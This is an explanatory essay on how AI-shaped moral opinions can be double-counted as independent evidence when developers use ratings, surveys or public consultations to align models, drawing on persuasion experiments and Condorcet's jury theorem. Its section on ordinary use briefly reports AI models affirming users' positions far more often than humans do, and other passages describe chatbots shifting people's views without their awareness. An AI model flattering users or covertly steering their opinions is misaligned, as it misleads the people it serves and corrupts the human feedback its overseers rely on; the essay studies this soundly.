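# Circularity when AI-influenced human opinions are counted as moral evidence

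## How AI-shaped opinions return to AI as evidence

Developers of AI systems often use human moral opinion to guide how those systems should behave. They ask people to rate a model's answers, survey the public, or write down principles that a group of citizens supports. Many of the people they ask also use AI systems, and some have formed moral opinions with a system's help. A developer may then take such an opinion as independent support for a view that the developer's own model spread. This mistake is called circularity, which means treating an opinion as independent support for a view when the opinion came from a source that already expressed the view. It concerns anyone who uses people's moral opinions as moral evidence, meaning fallible signs of which moral view is correct or better supported.

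Suppose a father asks a chat assistant whether it would be wrong to read his sixteen-year-old daughter's private messages without telling her. The assistant says it would be, unless he has seen signs of serious danger. Thousands of other parents ask similar questions and get similar answers. Some months later, the developer asks raters to choose the best of several answers to the question. Most choose the one that condemns secret reading, and the developer adjusts the next model to give that answer more firmly. Secret reading may be wrong, but the ratings are weaker evidence of this than their number suggests, because many of the raters got that view from the previous model.

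### The loop in four steps

1. The model. After training, it tends to give one answer to the father's question. The tendency may come from the text it learned from, from earlier raters or from the developer's own rules.
2. The advice. Parents ask, and the model gives all of them that answer with small variations.
3. The opinion. Some parents adopt the answer, some thought so already, and some reject it. A year later few of them could say where their view came from.
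4. The aggregation. The developer collects opinions, combines them into a score or a set of principles, and adjusts the next model to fit. That model then starts giving advice.

The first three steps involve no error, since people learn from advisers all the time and a good adviser improves their opinions. The error occurs at the fourth step, when the developer adds up the opinions as though each person had reached hers without the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe the data on human preferences used in training as "erroneously assumed to be an independent source of truth uninfluenced by the LLM itself" (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chat assistants). They find a similar error among users, who treat the model as an objective third party and don't account for what it has been learning from people like them.

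Their formal model shows how the double counting works. Each party has an estimate of some unknown quantity and a precision, a number that rises with the party's certainty. Someone who hears another party's estimate adds that party's precision to her own, which is correct if the two have separate grounds. Suppose a parent and an AI system trust each other fully, and neither learns anything new about the question itself. The parent's own reflection supports a precision of 4, and the system starts at 0. The system learns the parent's view and repeats it with a precision of 4. The parent takes this for a second opinion and moves to 8. The system learns the view again, now at 8, and the parent adds that to the original 4 and reaches 12, although all the grounds anyone has for the view still support a precision of only 4.

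Those figures are only an illustration, and full trust is an extreme assumption. If each side counts the other's precision at half its stated value, the parent's total settles at about 5.3, which is still a third too high. The model also applies only to questions with a true value that people can estimate, so it fits a moral question only if there is something to be right or wrong about. Nobody in the example lies or reasons carelessly from what they believe about their sources. The error arises because they are wrong about where the second opinion came from.

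How far this happens in practice depends on how much AI systems change people's moral views, which experiments have to measure. The potential for influence is large. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those users ask moral questions, but it does mean that researchers recruiting a survey panel today can't presume its members have had no contact with an AI system. Advice from AI systems also comes from a more uniform source than older kinds of mass influence did. Qiu and colleagues contrast language models with recommender systems, which choose content for each user separately, whereas developers still mostly train language models on the preferences of all users together.

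### How human opinion reaches an AI system

The most direct route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then trains the main model towards answers with high predicted scores. The raters' choices are a training signal, meaning human ratings, choices or answers that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. If raters picked up their preferences from an earlier model, that doesn't make the predictions wrong, since the raters do have those preferences. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting agreement between raters and model as a reason to think the answers morally right.

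Surveys influence AI models less directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible answers to value-laden prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec and adopted some of them, so the opinions changed a document that guides the models but did not serve directly as training data.

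AI systems took part in nearly every stage of that survey. They wrote the answers that people ranked, and they ranked those answers according to the Spec. In one of the two procedures that OpenAI tried, a model also drafted the proposed changes. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had earlier trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The participants varied in how much they used AI. OpenAI listed sample size, the choice of prompts and the English-reading requirement among the survey's limitations, but not the possibility that AI systems had already influenced participants' views. So the 80 per cent figure compares two parties that may each have learned from the other. This does not show that the figure is too high, but a reader cannot take it as independent confirmation that the Spec is right. OpenAI did not present it that way;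 it wrote about legitimacy and reflecting a range of values.

A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned data from the same study into scores for comparing models. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. In the fuller version of the score, each criterion that an answer meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with sixteen raters therefore gets twice the multiplier of a criterion with one. The fourth root keeps criteria with many raters from dominating the score, but the formula does not adjust for where the raters' opinions came from. It also favours the criteria that the researchers supplied, because each criterion added by a participant was rated only by that participant.

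Public consultations ask for principles or priorities more than for ratings of particular answers. In *AI Risk Prioritization*, a consultation that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) held over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements about making AI safe for the public. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) connected a consultation to training. Members of the public deliberated on Polis, an online platform for large groups. The researchers turned their input into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, and fine-tuned a language model to follow it.

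OpenAI now routinely uses feedback of these kinds, and states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the Model Spec has changed as the company learns about user preferences and hears from the public. Other developers rely more on their own judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company intends its Claude models to have and directly shapes their training. A document of that sort can be mistaken in many ways, but it is not produced by tallying opinions, and the circularity problem arises only if the company later cites public agreement as proof that it chose well.

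The particular methods rest on a general proposal that an AI system's values should match the aggregate values of society. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls this social choice ethics and breaks it into three decisions about whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He thought actual systems of this kind were uncommon and mostly confined to research. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, use a broader definition. They regard RLHF itself as social choice, though its developers usually don't call it that and often don't apply the field's lessons. By this definition, a great many people already live with such systems. They also argue that consulting a crowd does not spare a developer any moral decisions, because someone must still choose whom to ask,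 how to combine the replies and what the combined result is for.

### Two reasons to count an opinion

Baum lists several reasons why designers might want an AI system to follow society's values. One is that they don't want to impose their own values on everyone else. Another is that they expect better results from considering many people's values than from considering a few. These two reasons sound alike and often appear together, but they require different ways of counting people's values.

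The hope of better results leads to evidential weighting, which weights an opinion by how much it should change our confidence in a moral claim. Suppose ten parents in the rating task all condemn secret reading, and all took that view from the assistant without examining it. We learn from the first parent's answer what the assistant told people, and we learn nothing more from the other nine. The ten opinions together are therefore no stronger as evidence than one, and that one is only as strong as the grounds for the model's answer. They may be even weaker evidence for the developer, because it knew what its model would answer before it asked anybody, and ten faithful copies of that answer give it no new reason to believe it.

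Reluctance to impose on people is a reason for interest-based weighting, which gives an opinion weight because its holder has a stake in the outcome, whether or not the opinion is correct. Suppose a developer asks ten parents from different households whether the assistant should help parents install software that copies a child's messages to the parents' phones, and all ten repeat the same advice. The decision still affects ten households, so a developer who threw out nine of the replies as duplicates would be ignoring nine families in a decision about their own homes.

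The choice of weighting also affects whom to ask. A childless schoolteacher who has watched hundreds of families handle the problem might deserve more evidential weight than most parents, though she has little at stake. A survey of parents also leaves out the sixteen-year-olds, who have a great deal at stake. Under interest-based weighting, that omission is a worse fault than any amount of copying among the parents.

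However, counting people by their interests does not make their stated opinions reliable. Baum points out that people do not necessarily value what is good for them. A father whose son is being courted by a drug dealer may have a strong interest in seeing the boy's messages, yet still repeat something he once read, that parents should never look. His interests still count fully, but his answer is a poor guide to them.

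A survey of AI-influenced opinions can be nearly worthless as evidence of what is morally correct and still work well as a measure of what participants prefer. A developer who reports that most participants preferred an answer should therefore say which purpose the figure serves. Hitzig and colleagues present their scores as a measure of fit with participants' preferences and say they are not trying to describe a single correct answer. The scores still measure that fit if some of the preferences came from a chatbot. The reasoning would be circular only if a reader then treated a high score as a sign of moral correctness.

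### Influence and circularity

The assistant influenced the father if its answer caused him to hold a different opinion than he otherwise would have. Circularity is a counting mistake made by the person who adds up the opinions, rather than by the people who hold them.

An AI can influence someone's opinion without making it circular to count that opinion as evidence. A mother reads the assistant's answer, remembers how her own parents' secret checking once kept her out of serious trouble, and concludes that the answer is wrong. The assistant prompted her to think about the question, but she did not copy its view. Another mother accepts the assistant's point about trust after testing it against what she knows of her daughter. Her agreement is weaker evidence than that of someone who reached the same view alone, since she might never have thought of the point herself. It is still stronger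 evidence than a copied opinion, since she could have found the point false and rejected it. Even pure copying doesn't distort the count if whoever does the counting knows about it and allows for it. Qiu and colleagues, who write about the danger of the loop, grant that influence by language models need not be harmful or irreversible.

The counting mistake can happen even if an AI system has not changed anyone's mind. Suppose no parent ever consulted the assistant, and the model learned from parents' ratings to condemn secret reading. If the developer then cites the model's agreement with the parents as further evidence, it has counted the parents' opinions twice. Surveying people who have never used AI would protect against counting opinions copied from the model, but it would not prevent this double counting.

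Three other problems accompany circularity and are easy to confuse with it. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of views or reasons across a population, and it can result from mass copying or from the spread of a good argument. Manipulation is influencing a person's views by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, though Baum uses the word much more broadly, for any action that shifts society's aggregate values in the direction the actor wants. Strategic misreporting is stating a view one does not hold, or overstating one, to change the collective result. For example, a parent who mildly dislikes an answer might rate it −10 to lower the average. AI may not have influenced her rating at all, so a developer who checked only for AI influence would accept it as sound.

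## Measuring how far AI has moved people's moral judgments

Researchers can estimate an AI assistant's influence on groups by comparing people who used it with similar people who did not. But nobody can observe what a particular father would have thought about secret reading if he had never asked the assistant.

A fair comparison requires randomly assigning people to use the AI or not. Parents who choose to consult an assistant may be more anxious or less sure of their views than other parents, so users and non-users could already have differed. Researchers also need each person's opinion from before the conversation, to see who moved and in which direction. They need a group who answer the same questions without AI, because people's answers also change between sittings for other reasons. They should ask again some weeks later, since a parent who agrees with the assistant at first may later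 drop the idea. They should also ask about something the AI never discussed. A father who repeats the assistant's answer about private messages may simply remember it, but if he also becomes stricter about diaries and phone tracking, he has adopted a more general view.

No experiment described below does all of this at once. The closest is a pair of studies from April 2026.

### A rule-based chatbot and an outcome-based one

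In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts break moral rules whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on well-being. In Study 1, participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each participant discussed every dilemma with one randomly assigned chatbot before giving a verdict. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers recruited 160 people from an online panel, of whom 34 dropped out and two were excluded, leaving 124. Participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, or two to three per dilemma.

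A simple count of verdicts would have been hard to interpret, because someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a great deal about the five or may just not mind killing very much. To separate these possibilities, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. Half of the dilemmas were conflict dilemmas, in which breaking a moral rule leads to a better outcome, for example torturing a prisoner to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other half were agreement dilemmas, in which the harm achieves too little to be worth it, for example because the bomb holds only paint, so rules and outcomes both count against it.

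The method supposes that concern for outcomes settles a person's verdict with probability U. When it doesn't, a rule against harm settles the verdict with probability D. The chance that she rejects the harm is then:

- in agreement dilemmas, U + (1 − U) × D
- in conflict dilemmas, (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 7 of 10 agreement dilemmas and 4 of 10 conflict dilemmas. Her U is 0.3 and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. If she later rejects it in 9 agreement dilemmas and 6 conflict dilemmas, her U is still 0.3 but her D has risen to about 0.86. She weighs outcomes as before but has become more reluctant to do harm. D can't be calculated when U is 1, because the formula then divides by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to drop one person from Study 1 and four from Study 2.

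They reported the gaps between groups as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The two groups were almost identical before the conversations. Straight afterwards, the people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D than the others by d = 0.90, and the people who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on U by d = 0.98. These gaps are large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 puts the average member of the higher-scoring group above about 82 per cent of the other group.

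Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, which seems generous for the rule-based score, whose gap had shrunk by about two fifths. Comparing each group with its own starting point shows less decay. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot kept about 72 per cent of their initial rise in D, and those who had talked to the outcome-based one kept about 81 per cent of their rise in U. Lyu and colleagues suggest that outcome-based influence may last longer, because the drop was statistically significant only for the rule-based group. But the two drops were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16 on the paper's standardised scale), and the fact that only one was significant does not establish that they differ.

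Study 1 had no group that answered without AI, so its gaps measure the distance between two groups that chatbots moved in opposite directions, which is larger than the effect of either chatbot alone. In Study 2, Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or no chatbot. Compared with people who worked alone, the rule-based chatbot's users scored higher on D by d = 0.77, and the outcome-based chatbot's users scored higher on U by d = 0.67. These figures are more useful than Study 1's for judging how far AI moved people's opinions. Study 2 did not replicate the finding that the rule-based chatbot left U unchanged. Its users scored lower on U by d = 0.75, about as large a change as the one in D.

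### Did the change last, and did it spread?

Participants in Study 1 saw the same 20 dilemmas three times and discussed each one with a chatbot. Two weeks later, some may have simply repeated verdicts they remembered. Lyu and colleagues chose the two-week gap partly to limit such memory effects, and 20 verdicts are a lot to remember. But recalling a few of them, or the gist of the chatbot's argument about one prisoner, is enough to make a participant look more persuaded than she would on a fresh case. Reusing the dilemmas probably inflates how persistent the chatbot's influence appears somewhat, but the design gives no way to tell by how much. The researchers could have found out by saving some dilemmas for the final session.

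The paper concludes that people internalised the chatbots' arguments, but a serious rival explanation is that they remembered their earlier verdicts. The distinction matters less to a developer surveying parents about secret reading, whose concern is whether the answers depend on its assistant. If a father gives the assistant's answer because he remembers settling the question that way with its help, his reply still depends on the assistant, whether or not the rest of his moral outlook has changed.

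In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also report changes that outlast a short conversation, so more than one team has reported lasting effects.

Study 2 tested whether the influence spread to other questions, though only in the same session. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private gun ownership. They rated their agreement with each policy and their likelihood of voting for it, both from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues then estimated an indirect effect, the part of the chatbot's effect that runs through a change in moral inclination. By this estimate, the rule-based chatbot raised D and thereby lowered agreement with ten policies and voting intentions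 for all 11. The largest fall in agreement was about half a point, for abortion freedom, and the smaller significant falls were about a fifth of a point. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argued that a person who is anxious not to do wrong will hesitate to endorse any change, while people who care about outcomes can disagree about what the outcomes will be. This would explain why the same chatbot lowered support for both abortion freedom and the death penalty. But the indirect effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but not to a level of D when they rated the policies. The link from D to the policy ratings is a correlation, and some other trait, such as general caution, could produce it. Several of the estimates also have margins of error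 that barely exclude zero.

### Influence from a writing tool

The chatbots in those studies argued openly, but autocomplete, the software that offers to finish a sentence as someone types, can influence people less obviously. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards both leaned towards that side.

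Members of the same team later ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Those who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the shift.

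About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. They chose whether to accept, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result suggests that looking for AI text can miss AI influence, because people can write a comment entirely by themselves and still express an opinion that the software suggested.

The second experiment fixed a weakness of the first by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Users of the biased tool again moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions stayed the same. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci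 told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. A developer therefore can't assume that a notice at the top of a questionnaire will undo a writing tool's effect on people's opinions.

It isn't clear why the tool works. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just written, infer their attitudes from it, or simply have one side's arguments fresher in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points to how writers take up a suggestion and fill it out with their own tone and experiences, which would make its origin hard to recognise later. Its account is not strictly causal. The two experiments also didn't follow anyone for weeks or months after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

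### When the AI argues back

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's argument can reverse a moral judgment people have already made. The participants were 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. They considered two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against whichever side they had taken, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

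In the switch version, 32 per cent of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in the footbridge version 37 per cent did. Older adults reversed more often than younger adults in both the switch version (39 against 23 per cent) and the footbridge version (41 against 32 per cent), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older adults did shift their ratings significantly further in the switch version. Age was also confounded with familiarity, since 84 per cent of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with only 12 per cent of the older group.

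The headline figures need some care. Going from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as a reversal, although it may be a small change of mind. Every participant saw a counterargument, so we can't tell how many would have crossed the midpoint on a second reading anyway. (Perhaps few would. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that, in the quite different task of judging whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, people changed about 33 per cent of their answers when an AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent when it agreed.) The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before the AI contradicted it, which may have made some feel they ought to reconsider. The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

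A reversal rate is also easy to confuse with the net change in approval. At first, about 65 per cent of Tamura's participants approved of diverting the trolley. If 32 per cent of supporters and 32 per cent of opponents had reversed, approval would have fallen only to about 55 per cent, because many of the changes would have cancelled out. An assistant that gives every parent the same answer about secret reading produces no such cancelling, so it could move the survey result further while changing far fewer minds.

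### Do people know that it happened?

A survey can measure AI's influence by asking people about it only if they can tell when they have been influenced. The earliest well-known experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), gave reason to doubt that they can. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others. The researchers showed these replies to 1,851 Americans, who then judged a trolley problem. People tended to agree with the reply they had seen, and in the footbridge version the advice changed the majority verdict.

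Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have judged the same without advice. Most of them may have been right, so this figure alone is weak evidence that people missed the chatbot's influence. The researchers therefore also examined the judgments people thought they would have made without advice. If participants could discount the chatbot's influence, these imagined judgments should have been similar whichever reply they had read, but they differed nearly as much as the real judgments did. Participants were less confident about others, estimating that only 67 per cent of them would have judged the same without advice.

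These results come from 767 people, 41 per cent of the sample. The researchers kept only those who could later identify both who had advised them and which way the advice went. They set this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the result, but it selects people by what they remembered after reading the advice. If people who dismissed the advice were also more likely to forget it, the rule removed many of those the advice had failed to move, and the effect looks larger than it was. The remaining sample was also small, with about 32 people for each of the 24 combinations of dilemma, advice, wording and adviser.

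The newer studies find the same lack of awareness. Most of Williams-Ceci's participants disagreed that the writing assistant had influenced them, and roughly three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* in Science News. In Tamura's study, neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who would reverse a judgment. Low confidence in one's first answer predicted reversals in the switch version, and finding the question difficult predicted them in both versions. So a survey can't identify the influenced opinions by asking people whether they trust chatbots or whether a chatbot changed their minds.

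### AI advice compared with human advice

Most of the experiments find that chatbots influence people's moral judgments about as much as other people do, but the experiments compare different things. If the effects are equal, AI influence may seem to need no special treatment, since people have always taken moral advice from one another.

Some studies change only the stated source of the advice. Krügel and colleagues attributed the same text to ChatGPT for half of their participants and to a moral adviser for the others. The label made no detectable difference in the switch version. In the footbridge version, advice labelled as human seems to have influenced judgments somewhat more, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan with advice attributed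 either to ChatGPT or to "an expert in morality". Unlike Krügel's study, his included answers from people who had received no advice, though these were a separate sample of 111 people who had answered a few weeks earlier. Advice under both labels moved judgments of the switch version to a similar degree, and under neither label did it have a detectable effect on the footbridge version. The footbridge finding is hard to reconcile with the American result, where the verdict had flipped.

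In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people random feedback about their own moral character, then asked which of two patients should receive a kidney. People whom a supposed AI had described as caring about life expectancy then favoured patients with more years left to live. The same kind of feedback had a stronger effect when it came from supposed expert psychologists, which suggests that AI and human feedback are not equally influential. The poster reporting the experiment gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

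In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared robot and human advisers whom people already knew. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a person. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, and received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Their answers changed in 49 per cent of cases with the robot and 48 per cent with the human, but with groups this small, a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction would also fit the data.

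The advisers then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even at the cost of more deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had moved, 28 moved again, and 16 ended up exactly where they had started. This needn't contradict the persistence that Lyu and colleagues found, because they didn't present the other side to their participants in the meantime. The second recommendation also suited most of the cadets better, since they had leaned towards protecting civilians from the beginning. Many wrote that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up for the risk.

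People can rate AI advice highly without following it, so its perceived quality doesn't measure its influence. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Their 187 judges, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. On influence, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's recommendations swayed people even when no argument came with them.

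One piece of moral advice from an AI probably moves people about as much as the same advice from a human, or somewhat less if the human counts as an expert. Tamura and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of persuasion in general, by Hölbling and others, that also found no consistent difference between AI and humans. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people will discount a view because they know it came from a machine. The two kinds of advice still differ for someone counting opinions, because an AI, unlike a relative, can advise millions of families.

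### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The table sets out what each design can support.

| Experiment | Groups compared | Opinion measured before? | Group without AI? | Later follow-up? | Questions the AI had not discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 1 | Rule-based or outcome-based chatbot | Yes | No | Two weeks | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 2 | Either chatbot, or none | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the same session |
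| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Autocomplete, list of arguments, or neither | No | Yes | No | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second experiment | Autocomplete with or without a warning, or none | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tamura and colleagues | Younger and older adults | Yes | No | No | No |
| Krügel and colleagues | Advice for or against, AI or human label | No | No | No | No |
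| Ikeda | Advice for or against, AI or human label | No | Separate sample | No | No |
| Tossell and colleagues | Robot or human adviser | Yes | No | No | No |

Even an experiment with a "yes" in every column would not fully measure AI's effect on a country's opinions. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers chose the AI's position by programming a chatbot to defend one theory, biasing the autocomplete or selecting replies that took a side. Ordinary assistants may set out both sides or decline to give a verdict, and *Reactive Writers* cautions that the persuasive effects it found may depend on an opinionated assistant. Ordinary assistants also tend to agree with the person asking. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026 in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did.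 If that is typical, everyday use may strengthen people's existing views more than it draws everyone towards one view, and an experiment that assigns the AI a fixed position would miss this effect.

The participants also hadn't gone looking for advice. A father who asks about his daughter's messages has a real decision to make, and may be less certain than someone recruited to judge trolley problems. Since uncertain people seem easier to move, the effect on him could be larger than the experiments suggest. It could also be smaller, because he knows his daughter, can talk to her other parent, and will find out what happens if he follows the advice. The cadets' quick return to their first answers shows how much a second opinion can matter. Even Tossell's field study provides only limited evidence here, because the cadets worked with the AI for three months but received moral advice only in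 a single exercise at the end. The models in these studies, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are also older than those people use now.

To estimate from an experiment how far AI has shifted a survey result, we also need to know how many people asked an assistant and what it told them. Suppose a fifth of all parents ask about secret reading, all of them get the same answer, and the advice raises support for that answer by 15 percentage points among those who ask. Support among all parents then rises by three points, or by seven and a half if half of them ask. An experiment can measure the 15-point effect, but the share of parents who ask has to come from records of real use.

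By 2026, many people in the groups without AI will have already used a chatbot at home, so such an experiment measures the effect of one more session. Any effect of earlier use on people's opinions is present in both groups, and it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

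## Working out what agreement is worth when opinions share an AI source

Suppose a developer finds that many parents in its survey got their view of secret reading from the developer's own assistant. It must still decide how much their agreement should raise its confidence that secret reading is wrong. Counting all their answers at full weight would overstate the evidence, but discarding them all might lose some of it. The mathematics for this problem began with an eighteenth-century argument about juries.

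### Why a large majority can be strong evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. When 101 people are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about five, so the majority is wrong only if the number is roughly two standard deviations or more below that average.

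An encyclopedia entry, *Jury Theorems* (2021), examines what the theorem assumes. Members must do better than a coin toss, and in Condorcet's version they must all do so by the same margin. One member's being right must not change the probability that another is right. The question must also have a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes. (Even people who all want the correct verdict can have reasons to vote against their own beliefs, a complication that belongs with strategic misreporting.)

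It is hard to show that people do better than chance on moral questions. One general argument, from Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* (which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry), is that someone who noticed she was usually wrong could reverse her judgments. That works for weather forecasts, but hardly anyone gets feedback on moral judgments that would reveal a long run of mistakes.

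People who deny that moral questions have correct answers can't apply the theorem to morality as it stands, but they can still use parts of the argument. Moral disagreements often depend on facts, such as whether teenagers confide less in parents who read their messages, and the theorem applies to those. It also doesn't require moral facts that exist apart from human beings. The encyclopedia entry points out that if a society has already settled what counts as right, people can be correct or mistaken about what it settled. But the theorem is incompatible with the view that the survey itself makes an answer correct.

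Each person's answer may also track a truth about that person. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version in which people can be wrong about what they really prefer, but a large majority still tends to pick out what most of them prefer. An AI can spoil this evidence too, since a father who repeats the assistant's answer may tell us little about what he wants. Someone who rejects all of these readings can still give weight to people's interests, but has no reason to treat the size of a majority as a sign that it is right.

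### The AI as a common cause

People's opinions can be dependent even if they have never met. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who think better of a defendant when the sun is shining. Even if no juror influences another and we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror saying "innocent" is evidence that the weather is good, and therefore that the next juror will say "innocent" too. A secret ballot doesn't remove this dependence, because it only stops one vote from affecting another.

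An assistant that advises thousands of parents is a shared cause of their opinions, just as the weather can be a shared cause of different events. In the diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect.

```
                   correct answer
                /        |        \
               v         v         v
      parent 1's        AI's        parent 2's
      own reasons      advice       own reasons
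               \       /    \       /
                v     v      v     v
               opinion 1    opinion 2
```

Suppose that secret reading is wrong, and we learn that the first parent thinks it acceptable. This makes it more likely that the AI gave bad advice, and so more likely that the second parent also thinks secret reading acceptable. But if we already know what the AI advised, we can't learn anything more about the second parent's opinion from the first's. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that opinions that don't affect one another are independent once we hold all their common causes fixed. In the usual modern form of Condorcet's theorem, only the correct answer is held fixed. This guarantees independence only if the correct answer is the sole common cause, which Dietrich and Spiekermann think is rare.

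The method can do without the arrows leading from the correct answer, which some readers will object to because they doubt that moral truths cause anything. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe jurors who learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase made the murder easier and also influenced the jurors, so it is a common cause of the guilt and the opinions, even though the guilt did not cause the opinions. Similarly, secret reading damages trust, and that damage could both make the reading wrong and lead people to think it wrong.

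Holding the AI's advice fixed makes people's opinions independent again, but we can then no longer assume that people are competent on every question. They may be right more often than not across all questions, but they will mostly be wrong on those where they followed bad advice from the AI. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with probability p above one half, and hard ones, on which each is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority then approaches the proportion of easy problems rather than 1. If people follow an assistant that is right on seven questions in ten, the majority will be right on about seven in ten, however many people the developer asks.

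The majority in a large survey can be right less often than a single person. Suppose the AI is right on six questions in ten, and 90 per cent of people are right on those. On the other four, its advice misleads people, and only 45 per cent are right. A person picked at random is right 72 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45), but the majority in a very large survey is right only 60 per cent of the time, because it is wrong on the questions where slightly fewer than half of people are right. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that this can happen when people's probabilities of being right on easy and hard questions lie at different distances from one half.

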